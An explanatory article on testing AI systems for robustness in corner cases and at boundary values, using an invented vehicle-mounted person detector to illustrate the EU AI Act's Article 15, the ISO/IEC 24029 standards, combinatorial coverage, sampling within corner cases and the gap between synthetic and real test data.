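# Testing the robustness of AI systems on corner cases and boundary values

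## What is tested, and who requires it

Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions vary or become unusual. An assessor tests it by running the system in the conditions where it is most likely to fail and measuring how often it does. Developers do this for their own purposes before a release. For AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, the test results will also become part of the evidence a provider needs before selling the product.

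Ordinary test scores do not supply that evidence, because an average can hide a failure. In an invented example, an industrial vehicle carries a camera, and a detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person. The vehicle slows down at a score of 0.50 or more. If the detector misses someone, a bumper switch is the last protection. The manufacturer intends the detector for light of 10 to 100,000 lux (from a dimly lit yard to full sun), for people 2 to 25 m away and for rain of 0 to 10 mm per hour. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 images, each with a person in it, and the detector misses 50 of them, or 0.5%. Of the 10,000 images, 50 show a distant person in near-darkness and heavy rain, and 20 of the misses are among these. The detector therefore misses 40% of the people in those conditions and 0.3% of everybody else.

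*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), Part 1 of a series from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes a related effect. Precision or recall over a whole dataset can mislead when one class far outnumbers another, so a tester can instead compute the measure for each class and average the results. For the vehicle, even that would hide the difference, since 40% and 0.3% average to about 20%. The tester has to report results for the dark, wet, distant images separately.

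### Terms

In Part 1, ISO/IEC defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so a usable claim needs two additions, which Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call robustness "of what" and robustness "to what". For the vehicle, the share of people the detector finds must hold steady in poor light, in rain and at a distance. The choice of quantity depends on which error does more harm. A video filter for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless films, while a shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms in order to catch most of them. The vehicle resembles the shop, since slowing down for a shadow only delays it by a few seconds and missing a person can kill them.

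The **domain of use** is the set of inputs and conditions for which the provider intends the system. It is described by attributes with ranges or categories. The vehicle's domain has three attributes, each with a numerical range; a speech recogniser's domain might have a category such as "German as spoken in Germany". The legal counterpart is the "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers therefore set the limits of the domain themselves. A narrower domain requires less testing, but customers may then rely on the system in fewer situations.

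A **corner case** is a rare or difficult combination of conditions, each of which may be ordinary alone. The vehicle's corner case A combines light under 20 lux, rain above 8 mm per hour and a distance over 20 m. The detector may handle each condition alone and still fail when all three coincide. An **edge case** is a situation in which one attribute is at or near the end of its permitted range, such as a person 24.8 m away on a dry, bright day. Many writers call any rare input an edge case, and in Part 1 ISO/IEC tells test planners to specify edge cases but does not define the term.

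A **boundary value** is an input at, just inside or just outside a limit where the required behaviour changes. For a range that ends at 25 m, a tester would place a person at 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 m.

A **perturbation** is a defined change to an input, such as noise, blur or a typing error. The tester takes an input that the system handles correctly, alters it in a known way and checks the output. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a system that sorts false reports from genuine ones. The tester changes 5% of the words in each report at random and checks whether the system sorts the reports the same way. A pass applies only to inputs close to the reports the tester started from and does not guarantee the same result for other reports in the database.

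Five more terms belong to the measurement itself. All figures in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | The score at which the system switches from one output to another | 0.50: at 0.49 the vehicle keeps its speed |
| Failure rate | The share of test cases from a stated population on which the system breaks its requirement | 2 people missed in 400 scenes of corner case A: 0.5% |
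| Upper confidence bound | The highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level | For the same 2 misses in 400, about 1.6% at 95% confidence |
| Minimum acceptable level | The robustness value, fixed before testing, below which the system does not pass | At most 1% of people missed in corner case A |
| Performance drop | Performance under normal conditions minus performance under the unusual condition | 99.7% of people found normally, 99.5% in corner case A: a drop of 0.2 percentage points |

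### Inside and outside the domain

The meaning of a bad test result depends on whether the test falls inside the system's intended domain. The draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) separates in-domain robustness, which concerns outliers, rare events and other special conditions within the intended domain, from out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns conditions that typically occur outside it. Its running example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone or a technical term borrowed from English tests in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests out-of-distribution robustness. A poor score on Austrian German doesn't mean the product fails to do what the developer promised, but it is useful to anyone who plans to use it in Austria.

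The distinction between in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness is not always clear. The ISO/IEC draft also counts a change in proportions as an out-of-distribution matter. For example, a recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women may perform differently where 80% of speakers are men, even though every voice is within the domain. But the draft also discusses distribution shift under its heading on in-domain robustness. An organisation can deal with this overlap by documenting which kind of robustness it is assessing, as the draft requires.

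The vehicle's domain includes a person at 22 m in 18 lux and 9 mm of rain per hour, so the detector has to find that person. Snow and a yard lit at 5 lux are outside the domain. In those conditions, the manufacturer can reasonably require instead that the system detect that it has left its domain and stop or hand over to a driver. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, which AESIA quotes at length, mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation outside predetermined boundaries. A tester can measure how well the system detects that it has left its domain by the share of out-of-domain inputs it flags.

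### Who checks, and with what force

A conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets the requirements that apply to it. For high-risk AI, the AI Act's definition refers to the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, as shown in the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These include robustness, along with risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

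Either the provider or a notified body carries out the assessment. A provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, the Act's two procedures correspond to long-standing modules of EU product law. In module A the manufacturer checks its own product, and in module H1 a notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design.

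The procedure depends on why a system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including education, employment and law enforcement. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently involve a notified body, so the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants assesses the tool itself before putting it on the market. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI safety component in a product covered by one of them generally goes through that law's procedure. If that law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, they can still do so.

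A notified body first examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets access to the training, validation and test data. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it may obtain access to the trained model and its parameters on a reasoned request. It must refuse the certificate if the system does not meet the requirements. CEN-CENELEC's description of these powers is based on the Act's text as of February 2024. The powers give the provider a good reason to design a robustness test that an outsider could repeat.

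Laws, standards and guidance differ in how binding they are. An EU regulation is directly binding in every member state. Standards are voluntary, but meeting a harmonised standard, which is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the part of the law that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to argue against that presumption. A technical report gives background and creates no such presumption. Guidance has even less weight. AESIA's guide on robustness, for example, offers practical recommendations and includes a notice that it is not legally binding.

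### The duty in Article 15

In the European Commission's online edition of *Article 15*, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The bumper switch in the invented vehicle is an example of such redundancy. Systems that continue to learn after sale need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, including inputs crafted to make the model err.

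The article sets no numerical levels. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but does not require the same for robustness. Paragraph 2 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to encourage. Tamponi and colleagues describe the provisions as vague, with general objectives but no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They attribute this to the Act's horizontal design, in which one text covers every kind of AI system. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also identify legal shortcomings in the article in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

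A single figure in the law would hardly help, because a miss rate that is acceptable for a spam filter would be dangerous in a vehicle. Particular uses need their own figures or methods, and until standards supply them, each provider has to choose a level and defend it.

The duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products of Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

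If the invented vehicle counts as machinery, different rules apply. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation into Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for AI, a manufacturer can use those adopted under the AI Act. The manufacturer would therefore meet the substance of Article 15 at about the same time, but under the Machinery Regulation.

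### Where the standards stand

Late standards were one of the reasons that the European Union gave for the postponement. On robustness, the ISO/IEC 24029 series is the furthest along:

- Part 1, the overview, appeared in March 2021 as a technical report.
- Part 2, on formal methods, dates from 2023.
- Part 3, on statistical methods, was a Draft International Standard on 8 December 2025. Its cover carries the warning that the text may change and that nobody may yet refer to it as an International Standard, so an assessor should look up its current stage before citing a clause.

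Part 1 sets no requirements for a product to conform to, so Tamponi and colleagues overstate its status when they at one point call its European adoption a harmonised standard. They doubt that Part 3 can give enough detail for very different uses, and point out that the series covers only neural networks.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, is meant to fill the gap in Europe. In December 2025 AESIA listed it as still under development and expected it to become the foundational standard for assessing both properties once it is formally adopted as a harmonised standard. Until the Official Journal cites it, following the draft may be good practice but gives no presumption of conformity.

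### Three kinds of method and six steps

Part 1 sorts the available methods into three classes. Statistical methods run the system on defined datasets and compute measures that others can reproduce, such as the share of people missed. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole region of inputs, for example that changing the brightness by less than a given amount never alters the output. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial where engineers watch the vehicle operate.

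Each method assesses only part of a system's robustness. Test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee how the system will behave on other inputs, and mathematical analysis of a large network usually requires approximations. Formal methods are best at checking stability, which is different from robustness. For example, a detector that misses a person in every version of an image is perfectly stable but not robust. ISO/IEC notes that assessors combine methods in practice.

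The same document sets out a workflow of six steps, shown here with the invented vehicle:

1. **Objective.** State what must hold, under which conditions and by which metric. For the vehicle: at most 1% of people missed in corner case A.
2. **Plan.** Choose the methods, find the corner cases and boundary values, decide where the data will come from, and write a protocol that also covers analysis and record-keeping.
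3. **Test.** Run the protocol in the real world, in simulation or in both.
4. **Analysis.** Compute the metrics from step 1. For a failure rate this includes its upper confidence bound.
5. **Interpretation.** Work out what the figures mean for the decision, for instance whether rain from a sprinkler resembles rain in a yard.
6. **Decision.** Compare the result with the criteria from step 1 and record whether the system met them.

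If it did not, the process returns to whichever earlier step was deficient, and the remedies in Part 1 include adding goals, changing metrics and planning new tests. This freedom needs a limit, because a team that has seen its failures can often find a metric that no longer counts them as failures. The draft of Part 3 partly provides one by requiring the assessor to set the threshold before the assessment. A team that changes its metric after a failed test should therefore set a new threshold before testing again, and then test on data it has not yet seen.

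## Finding corner cases and building test sets for them

A tester checking how the detector performs in rare conditions needs a list of those conditions, and then images that show them. Both depend on how precisely the manufacturer has described the domain of use.

### Describing the domain

A usable description of the data needs more than ranges, because a tester cannot tell from the vehicle's light range whether seeing a person at 15 lux is common or rare. The draft of Part 3 of the robustness series therefore lists expected distributions, along with ranges and categories, among the things a developer can record about the data. ISO/IEC closed the vote on this draft on 28 April 2026.

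Aviation guidance also covers dependencies between attributes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the agency. The project adopts the agency's definition of a domain as a set of operating parameters with their ranges and distributions, where the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

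The vehicle's three attributes cover the surroundings but not the person in front of the camera. Suppose the manufacturer adds clothing and posture for test planning and divides each attribute into four levels. The percentages, which are invented, are shares of all encounters between a vehicle and a person.

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (lux) | 10 to under 20: 20% | 20 to under 200: 30% | 200 to under 10,000: 35% | 10,000 to 100,000: 15% |
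| Rain (mm/h) | none: 70% | up to 4: 15% | over 4 to 8: 10% | over 8 to 10: 5% |
| Distance (m) | 2 to 5: 15% | over 5 to 10: 25% | over 10 to 20: 35% | over 20 to 25: 25% |
| Clothing | high-visibility: 60% | light: 15% | dark: 20% | hooded rain cape: 5% |
| Posture | upright: 85% | bending: 8% | crouching: 5% | lying: 2% |

Corner case A combines the lowest light, the heaviest rain and the greatest distance. If the three were unrelated, it would make up 20% × 5% × 25% = 0.25% of encounters. But suppose heavy rain at these sites falls mostly at night, so that 40% of encounters in heavy rain are under 20 lux. Corner case A then makes up 5% × 40% × 25% = 0.5% of encounters. A manufacturer who ignored the link between rain and darkness would underestimate its frequency by half.

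Weather records, shift plans and the vehicles' own logs can supply such percentages, but nobody can write down the probability of every image a camera may record. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, propose instead describing a procedure that could, at least in theory, be used to gather random samples one at a time. They call the result a technical distribution and want it to include details such as the camera's resolution. For the vehicle, the procedure might be to pick a customer's yard at random, then an hour in the past year when a vehicle was working there, then a moment in that hour when a person was 2 to 25 m ahead. The wording is precise enough if engineers who had no part in the development understand it the same way.

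### From the domain down, and from failures up

ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes two ways of finding the conditions worth testing in a domain. In the top-down approach, a tester splits the domain into attributes and levels and then combines them. This requires no working system, so the draft recommends it at the start of a project. The results are limited by the list of attributes, which may be incomplete.

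A tester working bottom-up starts with failures, near misses and field data and looks for what they have in common. The vehicle's bumper switch is a good source of such data. Each time it stops the vehicle, the detector may have missed somebody, so the manufacturer can save the last ten seconds of video for an engineer to review. If 9 of the first 14 recordings show people carrying large sheets of cardboard, the tester adds "carried objects" as a sixth attribute. According to ISO/IEC, a developer who discovers a new risk this way during development must also set and justify a threshold for it.

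Near misses are harder to collect, because someone the detector overlooked never touches the bumper if they step aside in time. The manufacturer can look for these cases by running a larger, slower detector over stored video and reviewing every moment where the two disagree, although this won't find people whom both detectors missed.

### Covering combinations

Five attributes with four levels each give 1,024 combinations. A simulator can render that many scenes overnight, but a team with a sprinkler and a dummy in a real yard cannot stage them all. Combinatorial coverage reduces the number of tests. Its most common form requires only that every pair of levels from different attributes, such as "lying" and "over 20 m", occurs together in at least one test.

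Covering every pair of levels takes at least 16 tests, because light and rain alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels and each test can include only one of them. Sixteen tests are also enough. The five attributes form ten pairs of attributes, each with 16 pairs of levels, so there are 160 pairs of levels to cover. Each test covers ten of them, one for each pair of attributes, so a plan that never repeats a pair of levels covers all 160 in 16 tests. Such a plan exists for five attributes with four levels each.

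The 16 tests may well miss corner case A, which needs three conditions at once. Light, rain and distance have 64 combinations, and the tests cover only 16 of them. Covering every combination of three levels takes at least 64 tests, and 64 are enough for these five attributes. Corner case A then appears exactly once, with one type of clothing and one posture, so if the detector finds that person, the tester still learns very little about whether it would find another.

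The method also relies on an assumption from ordinary software, that a fault is often in code that runs only when two or three settings coincide. A neural network has no such code, and its errors may depend on all five attributes or on something outside the table. Combinatorial coverage is still useful for spreading a small number of tests over a large domain. When a test fails or nearly fails, the tester should examine that combination with many more scenes.

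Some combinations cannot occur, such as full sun during the heaviest rain. In its guidance for machine learning, EASA asks applicants to identify infeasible corner cases, and the tester has to remove these before making the plan. The pairs that would have shared a test with an impossible one must then go into other tests, so the plan may need more than 16. ISO/IEC's draft requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then "meaningful combinations" of them. It does not prescribe a degree of coverage, so the tester has to justify the choice of combinations.

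### Sparse regions and automated search

Another method looks for gaps in the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an input, together with its correct label, whose probability under the training data is close to zero. In practice a tester estimates this from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output:

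1. Run the training images through the network and store the activations for each.
2. Do the same for a new image.
3. Measure how far its activations lie from those of the nearest training images.
4. Put the most distant images on a list for a person to inspect.

Schmidt and colleagues use such nearest-neighbour distances, or estimate the density by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the activations. EASA describes a related measure called surprise adequacy. One version estimates how densely the training activations are packed around those of the new image and takes the negative logarithm, so rarer patterns get higher scores.

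An unusual image may be neither difficult nor important. A pink forklift may differ greatly from all the training images yet not affect whether the detector finds the person beside it. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tries to filter out such cases by counting only relevant objects that the system could not predict and that appear in a relevant location. An aircraft entering the picture from above would be unpredictable but harmless to a car, so it would not count. The proposed detector predicts the next video frame, measures the error and checks whether it falls on a relevant object in a relevant location. The evidence for the complete detector comes from preliminary, qualitative experiments, partly because recordings with labelled corner cases were lacking.

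Under the definition by training data, a condition stops being a corner case once a developer adds it to the training set, an odd consequence that Schmidt and colleagues accept. The vehicle's manufacturer could train on 500 dark, wet, distant scenes and remove corner case A from the list, but people would still walk through the yard in the dark and the rain, and nobody would know whether the training had worked. For testing, the manufacturer should therefore define corner cases by the domain and use sparse regions only to find candidates.

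Testers can use automated search to find failures directly. A program sets the light, rain, distance, clothing and posture in a simulator, renders the scene and records the detector's score. It might start with 200 random scenes, keep the 20 with the lowest scores, change each slightly and render them again. The scores guide the search before anything has failed, because a change that lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60 is worth pursuing even though the vehicle would still slow down. After several rounds the program may have found dozens of scenes that score below 0.50, and the tester can look for conditions they share.

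The program kept moving towards scenes that cause failures, so the share of failures among these scenes can't be used as a failure rate. Some of the failures may also come from a fault in the simulator, such as raindrops drawn too large, so the tester should restage some of the scenes in a real yard.

A more systematic alternative is to vary the simulator's settings according to a plan. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) applies the statistical design of experiments to image generators that have separate controls for lighting, viewpoint, material and occlusion. If the vision model's performance drops sharply at levels of a factor that were rare or absent in training, the tester diagnoses a coverage gap, and the suggested remedy is to generate training images that vary that factor. The tester can't reuse the diagnostic images to show that the remedy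 worked.

### What aviation and road researchers count as a corner case

EASA's definitions differ from those used for the vehicle. EASA defines an edge case as a situation in which one parameter has a rare value, whether or not that value is near the end of a range. A person lying down would qualify, although posture isn't measured on a scale with ends. In a corner case, at least two parameters have rare values. Read literally, this excludes corner case A, because only the rain is rare. A fifth of encounters take place in such poor light and a quarter at such a distance. The MLEAP report also cites a broader definition from the research literature, which corner case A does fit, under which a combination of normal conditions can be a corner case.

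EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that falls inside the domain as written but would have fallen outside it if the developer had included another parameter. For the vehicle, an example is a foggy scene at 50 lux with no rain and a person 10 m away. It satisfies every range in the table because visibility isn't one of the attributes.

The MLEAP team reviewed methods for detecting corner cases and found them immature. Most of the research concerned images and video, mainly for self-driving cars. Much less research covered text and time series, and for time series the report resorts to classical outlier tests, one of which flags a value if its deviation from the median is more than 4.5 times the median deviation. Most of the available software consisted of academic prototypes, each tied to a single research paper. The team judged test-based methods the most likely to work outside computer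 vision and to be usable in industry soon. In its advance assessment of methods for exploring corner cases, it rated statistical methods as suitable, formal methods as usable in combination with them, and empirical methods as usable only for very specific catastrophic scenarios.

In experiments on data quality, the project team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no tool it tested could isolate even some of them. Every method needed expert interpretation, and the experiments with speech data gave no helpful results. The project set numerical targets only for whole tasks: a word error rate of 10% for transcribing air traffic control, and 95% accuracy for finding damage on aircraft. The transcription target was meant to hold regardless of noise, accent and speed of speech, so a tester would need to measure the word error rate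 separately for each of these conditions.

Researchers in automated driving have sorted corner cases by what is unusual about them. The best-known taxonomy, which EASA reproduces, has five levels, ordered by how hard the cases are expected to be to detect. The last column of the table is invented.

| Level | What is unusual | Example on the road | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor values, in one spot or across the image | Dirt on the windscreen | A raindrop on the lens |
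| Domain | The appearance of the whole scene, but not its content | Fog or snow | Heavy rain in poor light |
| Object | Something absent from the training data | A bear | A person on a scooter |
| Scene | A familiar object in an odd place or number | A tree on the street | A person lying under a trailer |
| Scenario | A pattern over several images | Someone suddenly walks onto the street | Someone steps out from behind a container |

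*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) matches these levels with detection methods and notes that there is still no generally accepted definition of a corner case. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces a version of the taxonomy extended to laser scanners and radar, which includes cases such as interference between radar signals. A manufacturer that added radar to a vehicle would therefore have to look for corner cases in the radar data too.

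Schmidt and colleagues criticise the taxonomy for relying on examples that people find difficult. One version counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial self-driving systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They reduce the levels to two types. The first, changes that affect the whole image, covers the pixel and domain levels. The second, unfamiliar content in part of an image, covers objects and scenes. They leave out some scenarios in which the danger is something the camera cannot yet see, such as the person behind the container. No detector can find that person, so the manufacturer has to deal with the risk by controlling the vehicle's speed near containers.

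The taxonomy and the table of attributes complement each other. The taxonomy's levels are of little help in finding combinations, because corner case A would fall under the domain level for its light and rain, but its distance has no place in the taxonomy. By going through the levels one by one, however, the tester can notice things the manufacturer left out of the table, such as scooters and drops on the lens.

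### Three types of dataset and four ways to fill them

Once the tester has a list of corner cases, they collect data for them. ISO/IEC's draft describes three types of dataset, and the tester chooses among them based on what they want to compare.

- A **common dataset** is a single collection that resembles the data the system will receive in use. The tester usually applies a perturbation to it, such as artificial rain on 1,000 ordinary yard images. Comparing the outputs before and after does not require labels.
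- **Paired instances** consist of two versions of each case, one normal and one abnormal, which differ only in the condition under test. The tester could photograph a dummy at 22 m with the sprinkler off and then with it on.
- **Paired sets** are two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and origin. The tester could compare 2,000 images from dry days with 400 from wet nights.

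Paired sets are often the easiest to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. If the dry images come from a tidy warehouse yard and the wet ones from a scrapyard, a difference in the miss rate may be due to the scrap rather than the rain. The draft requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the two sets, and the normal set to be representative of the intended domain. With paired instances, the same dummy stands in the same place in both images, so only the rain can explain a difference, but the tester learns only about sprinkler rain on a dummy.

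The draft lists four ways to acquire the data: selecting suitable cases from existing recordings, generating new ones, searching a collection for pairs that differ in only one respect, and transforming existing data. A fixed camera in a yard is a good source of ready-made pairs because it records the same gate on dry and wet nights. The tester must document and justify the process, including the selection criteria and any software used. Without that record, an outsider could not tell whether the 400 wet images were all the wet images available or the 400 on which the detector did best.

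### Keeping test data independent

A test on images that resemble the training data measures memorization as much as robustness. Nessler and colleagues insist that no information about the test samples may reach the training process, either through correlations in the data or through the engineers' knowledge. The less strict ISO/IEC draft calls for test data whose content is independent of the training data as far as is reasonably practical.

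Independent test data is hard to get for corner cases because there is so little material. Suppose a manufacturer has video from only three nights of heavy rain. If an engineer splits the frames at random, frame 1,000 may go into the training set and the almost identical frame 1,001 into the test set. Splitting the video by night, site and person prevents this. Even then, 400 frames of the same worker on one night are not 400 independent trials, and a tester who counts them that way will report too much confidence.

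Artificial changes can also leak from training into testing. If the developer trained the detector with a particular rain filter and the tester applies the same filter, the result mainly shows that the detector has learned that filter. The tester should use a different filter or data recorded in real rain.

### When nobody is sure what the image shows

The detector has missed a person only if there was one in the scene. But in corner case A, the people who label the images are looking at the same dark, rainy scenes, and sometimes they cannot tell a crouching worker from a pile of sacks.

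Suppose labellers disagree about whether six of 400 scenes contain a person, and the other 394 contain one person each. The detector reported nobody in the six disputed scenes and missed two people in the rest. If the six scenes were all empty, it missed 2 of 394 people, or 0.5%. If each contained a person, it missed 8 of 400, or 2%. With a limit of 1%, the detector would pass in the first case and fail in the second. Leaving the six out would favour the detector, because they are likely to be the hardest scenes. The tester can report both figures, or settle the question with a source other than the camera, such as a position tag worn by the worker.

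Having a second person check the labels also helps. For their drone images, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, had one person mark the objects and another check for wrong categories, missing objects and badly drawn boxes, with a further review after any correction. Simulators avoid many labelling errors because whoever sets up the scene knows where the person is. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) reports, however, that images from generative AI look more plausible than conventional rendering but can introduce errors into the labels.

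### Do synthetic failures predict real ones?

Simulated and generated images let testers create corner cases, such as rain, on demand. Their value depends on whether the system fails on them as it does on real images, and research findings from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

Zhi and colleagues compared real and synthetic drone images in two settings. In the first, four AI systems searched for debris on roads in 76 real images and 200 that an image generator had made from real frames. All four did worse on the synthetic images. The best system's F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that were correct, fell from 0.742 to 0.667, and the weakest system's from 0.467 to 0.262. The four systems ranked in the same order on both sets, but only the best system's lead was statistically secure. The kinds of error also changed. The weakest system's false alarms rose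 from 1.9 to 10.2 per image, while it found about as much debris as before.

The second setting tested four other detectors on pedestrians and vehicles, and this time all of them scored higher on the synthetic images. The detector that ranked first on 1,610 real images came last on 446 synthetic ones. Its lead on the real images was only 1.3 points out of 100, and no confidence intervals were calculated for this comparison. The synthetic images also came from a collection built for other purposes, such as scenes of illegal fishing and water rescue. The result shows what can happen when a tester chooses synthetic data for its matching labels without checking that the scenes also match.

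The same paper also measures how many synthetic objects are as small as the smallest quarter of objects in real images, which is particularly relevant to a detector that must find distant people. In the water-rescue scenes, 0.35% were that small. A synthetic test set of this sort would contain hardly any objects equivalent to a person 24 m away.

Other work also finds that synthetic data can be harder or easier than real data. *What's in Common?* (2025) tested models that process both images and text and found synthetic images generally harder than real ones, perhaps because they contained unusual backgrounds and proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. *FailBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models judge whether a robot has completed its task, found simulated recordings about 1.3 points easier on average. The models ranked almost the same on simulated and real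 recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But their scores were closer together in simulation, so a small gap there may be larger on real recordings.

A simulator can match real tests in ranking or average score even when different scenes fail. Suppose a tester rebuilds 100 real scenes in a simulator, and the detector misses a person in ten of the real scenes and eleven of the simulated ones. The totals are close, but if only four scenes fail in both versions, the simulator predicted four of the ten real failures and raised seven false alarms. *WorldFailBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for world models, which are learned simulators that generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to. Some failures carried over correctly. In one example that did not, the robot failed while placing the third of several bowls, but in the generated version it failed earlier, while trying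 to pick up the first.

A tester can therefore use synthetic scenes to find candidate corner cases and vary one condition at a time, but needs a matched set of real scenes to show that failures found in simulation also occur in real scenes. This evidence applies to only one detector. In *FailBench*, two models' errors overlapped by 28% on average, so a new version of the vehicle's detector may fail in different scenes, and the tester should repeat the search.

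### Why a hand-picked set gives no failure rate

Suppose an experienced tester assembles 100 scenes that look difficult, and the detector misses 12 people. The 12% figure applies only to these scenes. A colleague with a different idea of "difficult" might have chosen scenes that gave 3% or 30%. Since no one knows how likely each scene was to be chosen, no formula can convert 12% into a failure rate for the yard, and a larger hand-picked set would have the same problem.

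Nessler and colleagues, one of whom worked for the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, argue that a modern network's behaviour cannot be derived from its design, so the only reliable evidence is a count of successes and failures on independent random samples from a defined domain. They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about a commercially important set will sooner or later get into training and make the results invalid.

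The argument is sound as a claim about failure rates, but hand-picked scenes are still useful. A single miss in a dark, wet yard disproves the claim that the detector never misses anyone there, and rerunning a collection of old failures is a quick way to check that a software update has not brought them back. The authors also acknowledge that random samples reveal little about attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately.

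Purely random sampling is an inefficient way to collect rare corner cases. Corner case A makes up 0.5% of encounters, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 examples of it. To obtain 400, the tester would have to collect around 80,000 encounters, nearly all of them irrelevant to the corner case. Nessler and colleagues allow a tester to draw more samples from critical regions if the tester adjusts the performance measures and supports the procedure with a precise mathematical argument.

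Random sampling within each corner case meets that condition. The tester draws encounters at random from corner case A only. The share of people missed in the sample then estimates the share missed in corner case A, however rare that case is in the field. The number of scenes needed depends on the required confidence. A figure for the whole domain also requires weighting each part's result by its frequency.

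With real recordings, the manufacturer could use weather and lighting data to list every hour that was dark and wet enough, draw hours from the list and pick one distant encounter at random from each. For staged tests, the tester would choose the light, rain, distance, clothing and posture at random. The draw has to follow the frequencies expected within the corner case. If most scenes are at 19 lux, 8.1 mm and 20.5 m, the result will be too favourable even though they all belong to corner case A.

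The same approach resolves a conflict over fixed test sets. Assessors want repeatable tests, while Nessler and colleagues want samples the developer has never seen. If the tester fixes the sampling procedure rather than the images, assessors can repeat the test on a new sample drawn by the same rules.

Sampling within corner cases works only for conditions that somebody has described. A tester who never thought of fog will not draw any foggy scenes. A random sample from the entire field is therefore also worth keeping, because unknown conditions can appear in it at their natural frequency. But the chance of including a rare condition is often small. If a dangerous condition arises once in 50,000 encounters, a random sample of 10,000 has an 82% chance of missing it, and the detector would then go into service untested under that condition.

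## Testing at boundary values and decision thresholds

A random sample rarely includes a case exactly at a limit. Software testers choose such cases deliberately because programmers often make mistakes at limits, for instance by writing "less than" instead of "at most". This method works for the ordinary code in an AI system, but testers have to adapt it for the learned model.

### Boundary value analysis in ordinary software

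The tester first divides the inputs into equivalence partitions, groups that the program should treat alike. The vehicle's light range has three partitions: under 10 lux, 10 to 100,000 lux, and over 100,000 lux. Boundary value analysis then tests the ends of each partition. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) explains the version taught by ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers.

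The method needs an ordered scale with a smallest step. Light is continuous, so the tester has to choose a precision, such as 0.1 lux. The lowest permitted value is then 10.0 lux, and the highest value below the range is 9.9 lux.

| Form | What the tester includes | Values at the 10 lux limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-value | Each boundary value and its nearest neighbour in the next group | 9.9 and 10.0 |
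| Three-value | Each boundary value and both its neighbours | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 |

The three-value form produces four values here because 9.9 and 10.0 are both boundary values, one for each group. Hamburg and Roman use "boundary value" only for the smallest and largest members of a group, so by their definition 9.8 and 10.1 are only neighbours.

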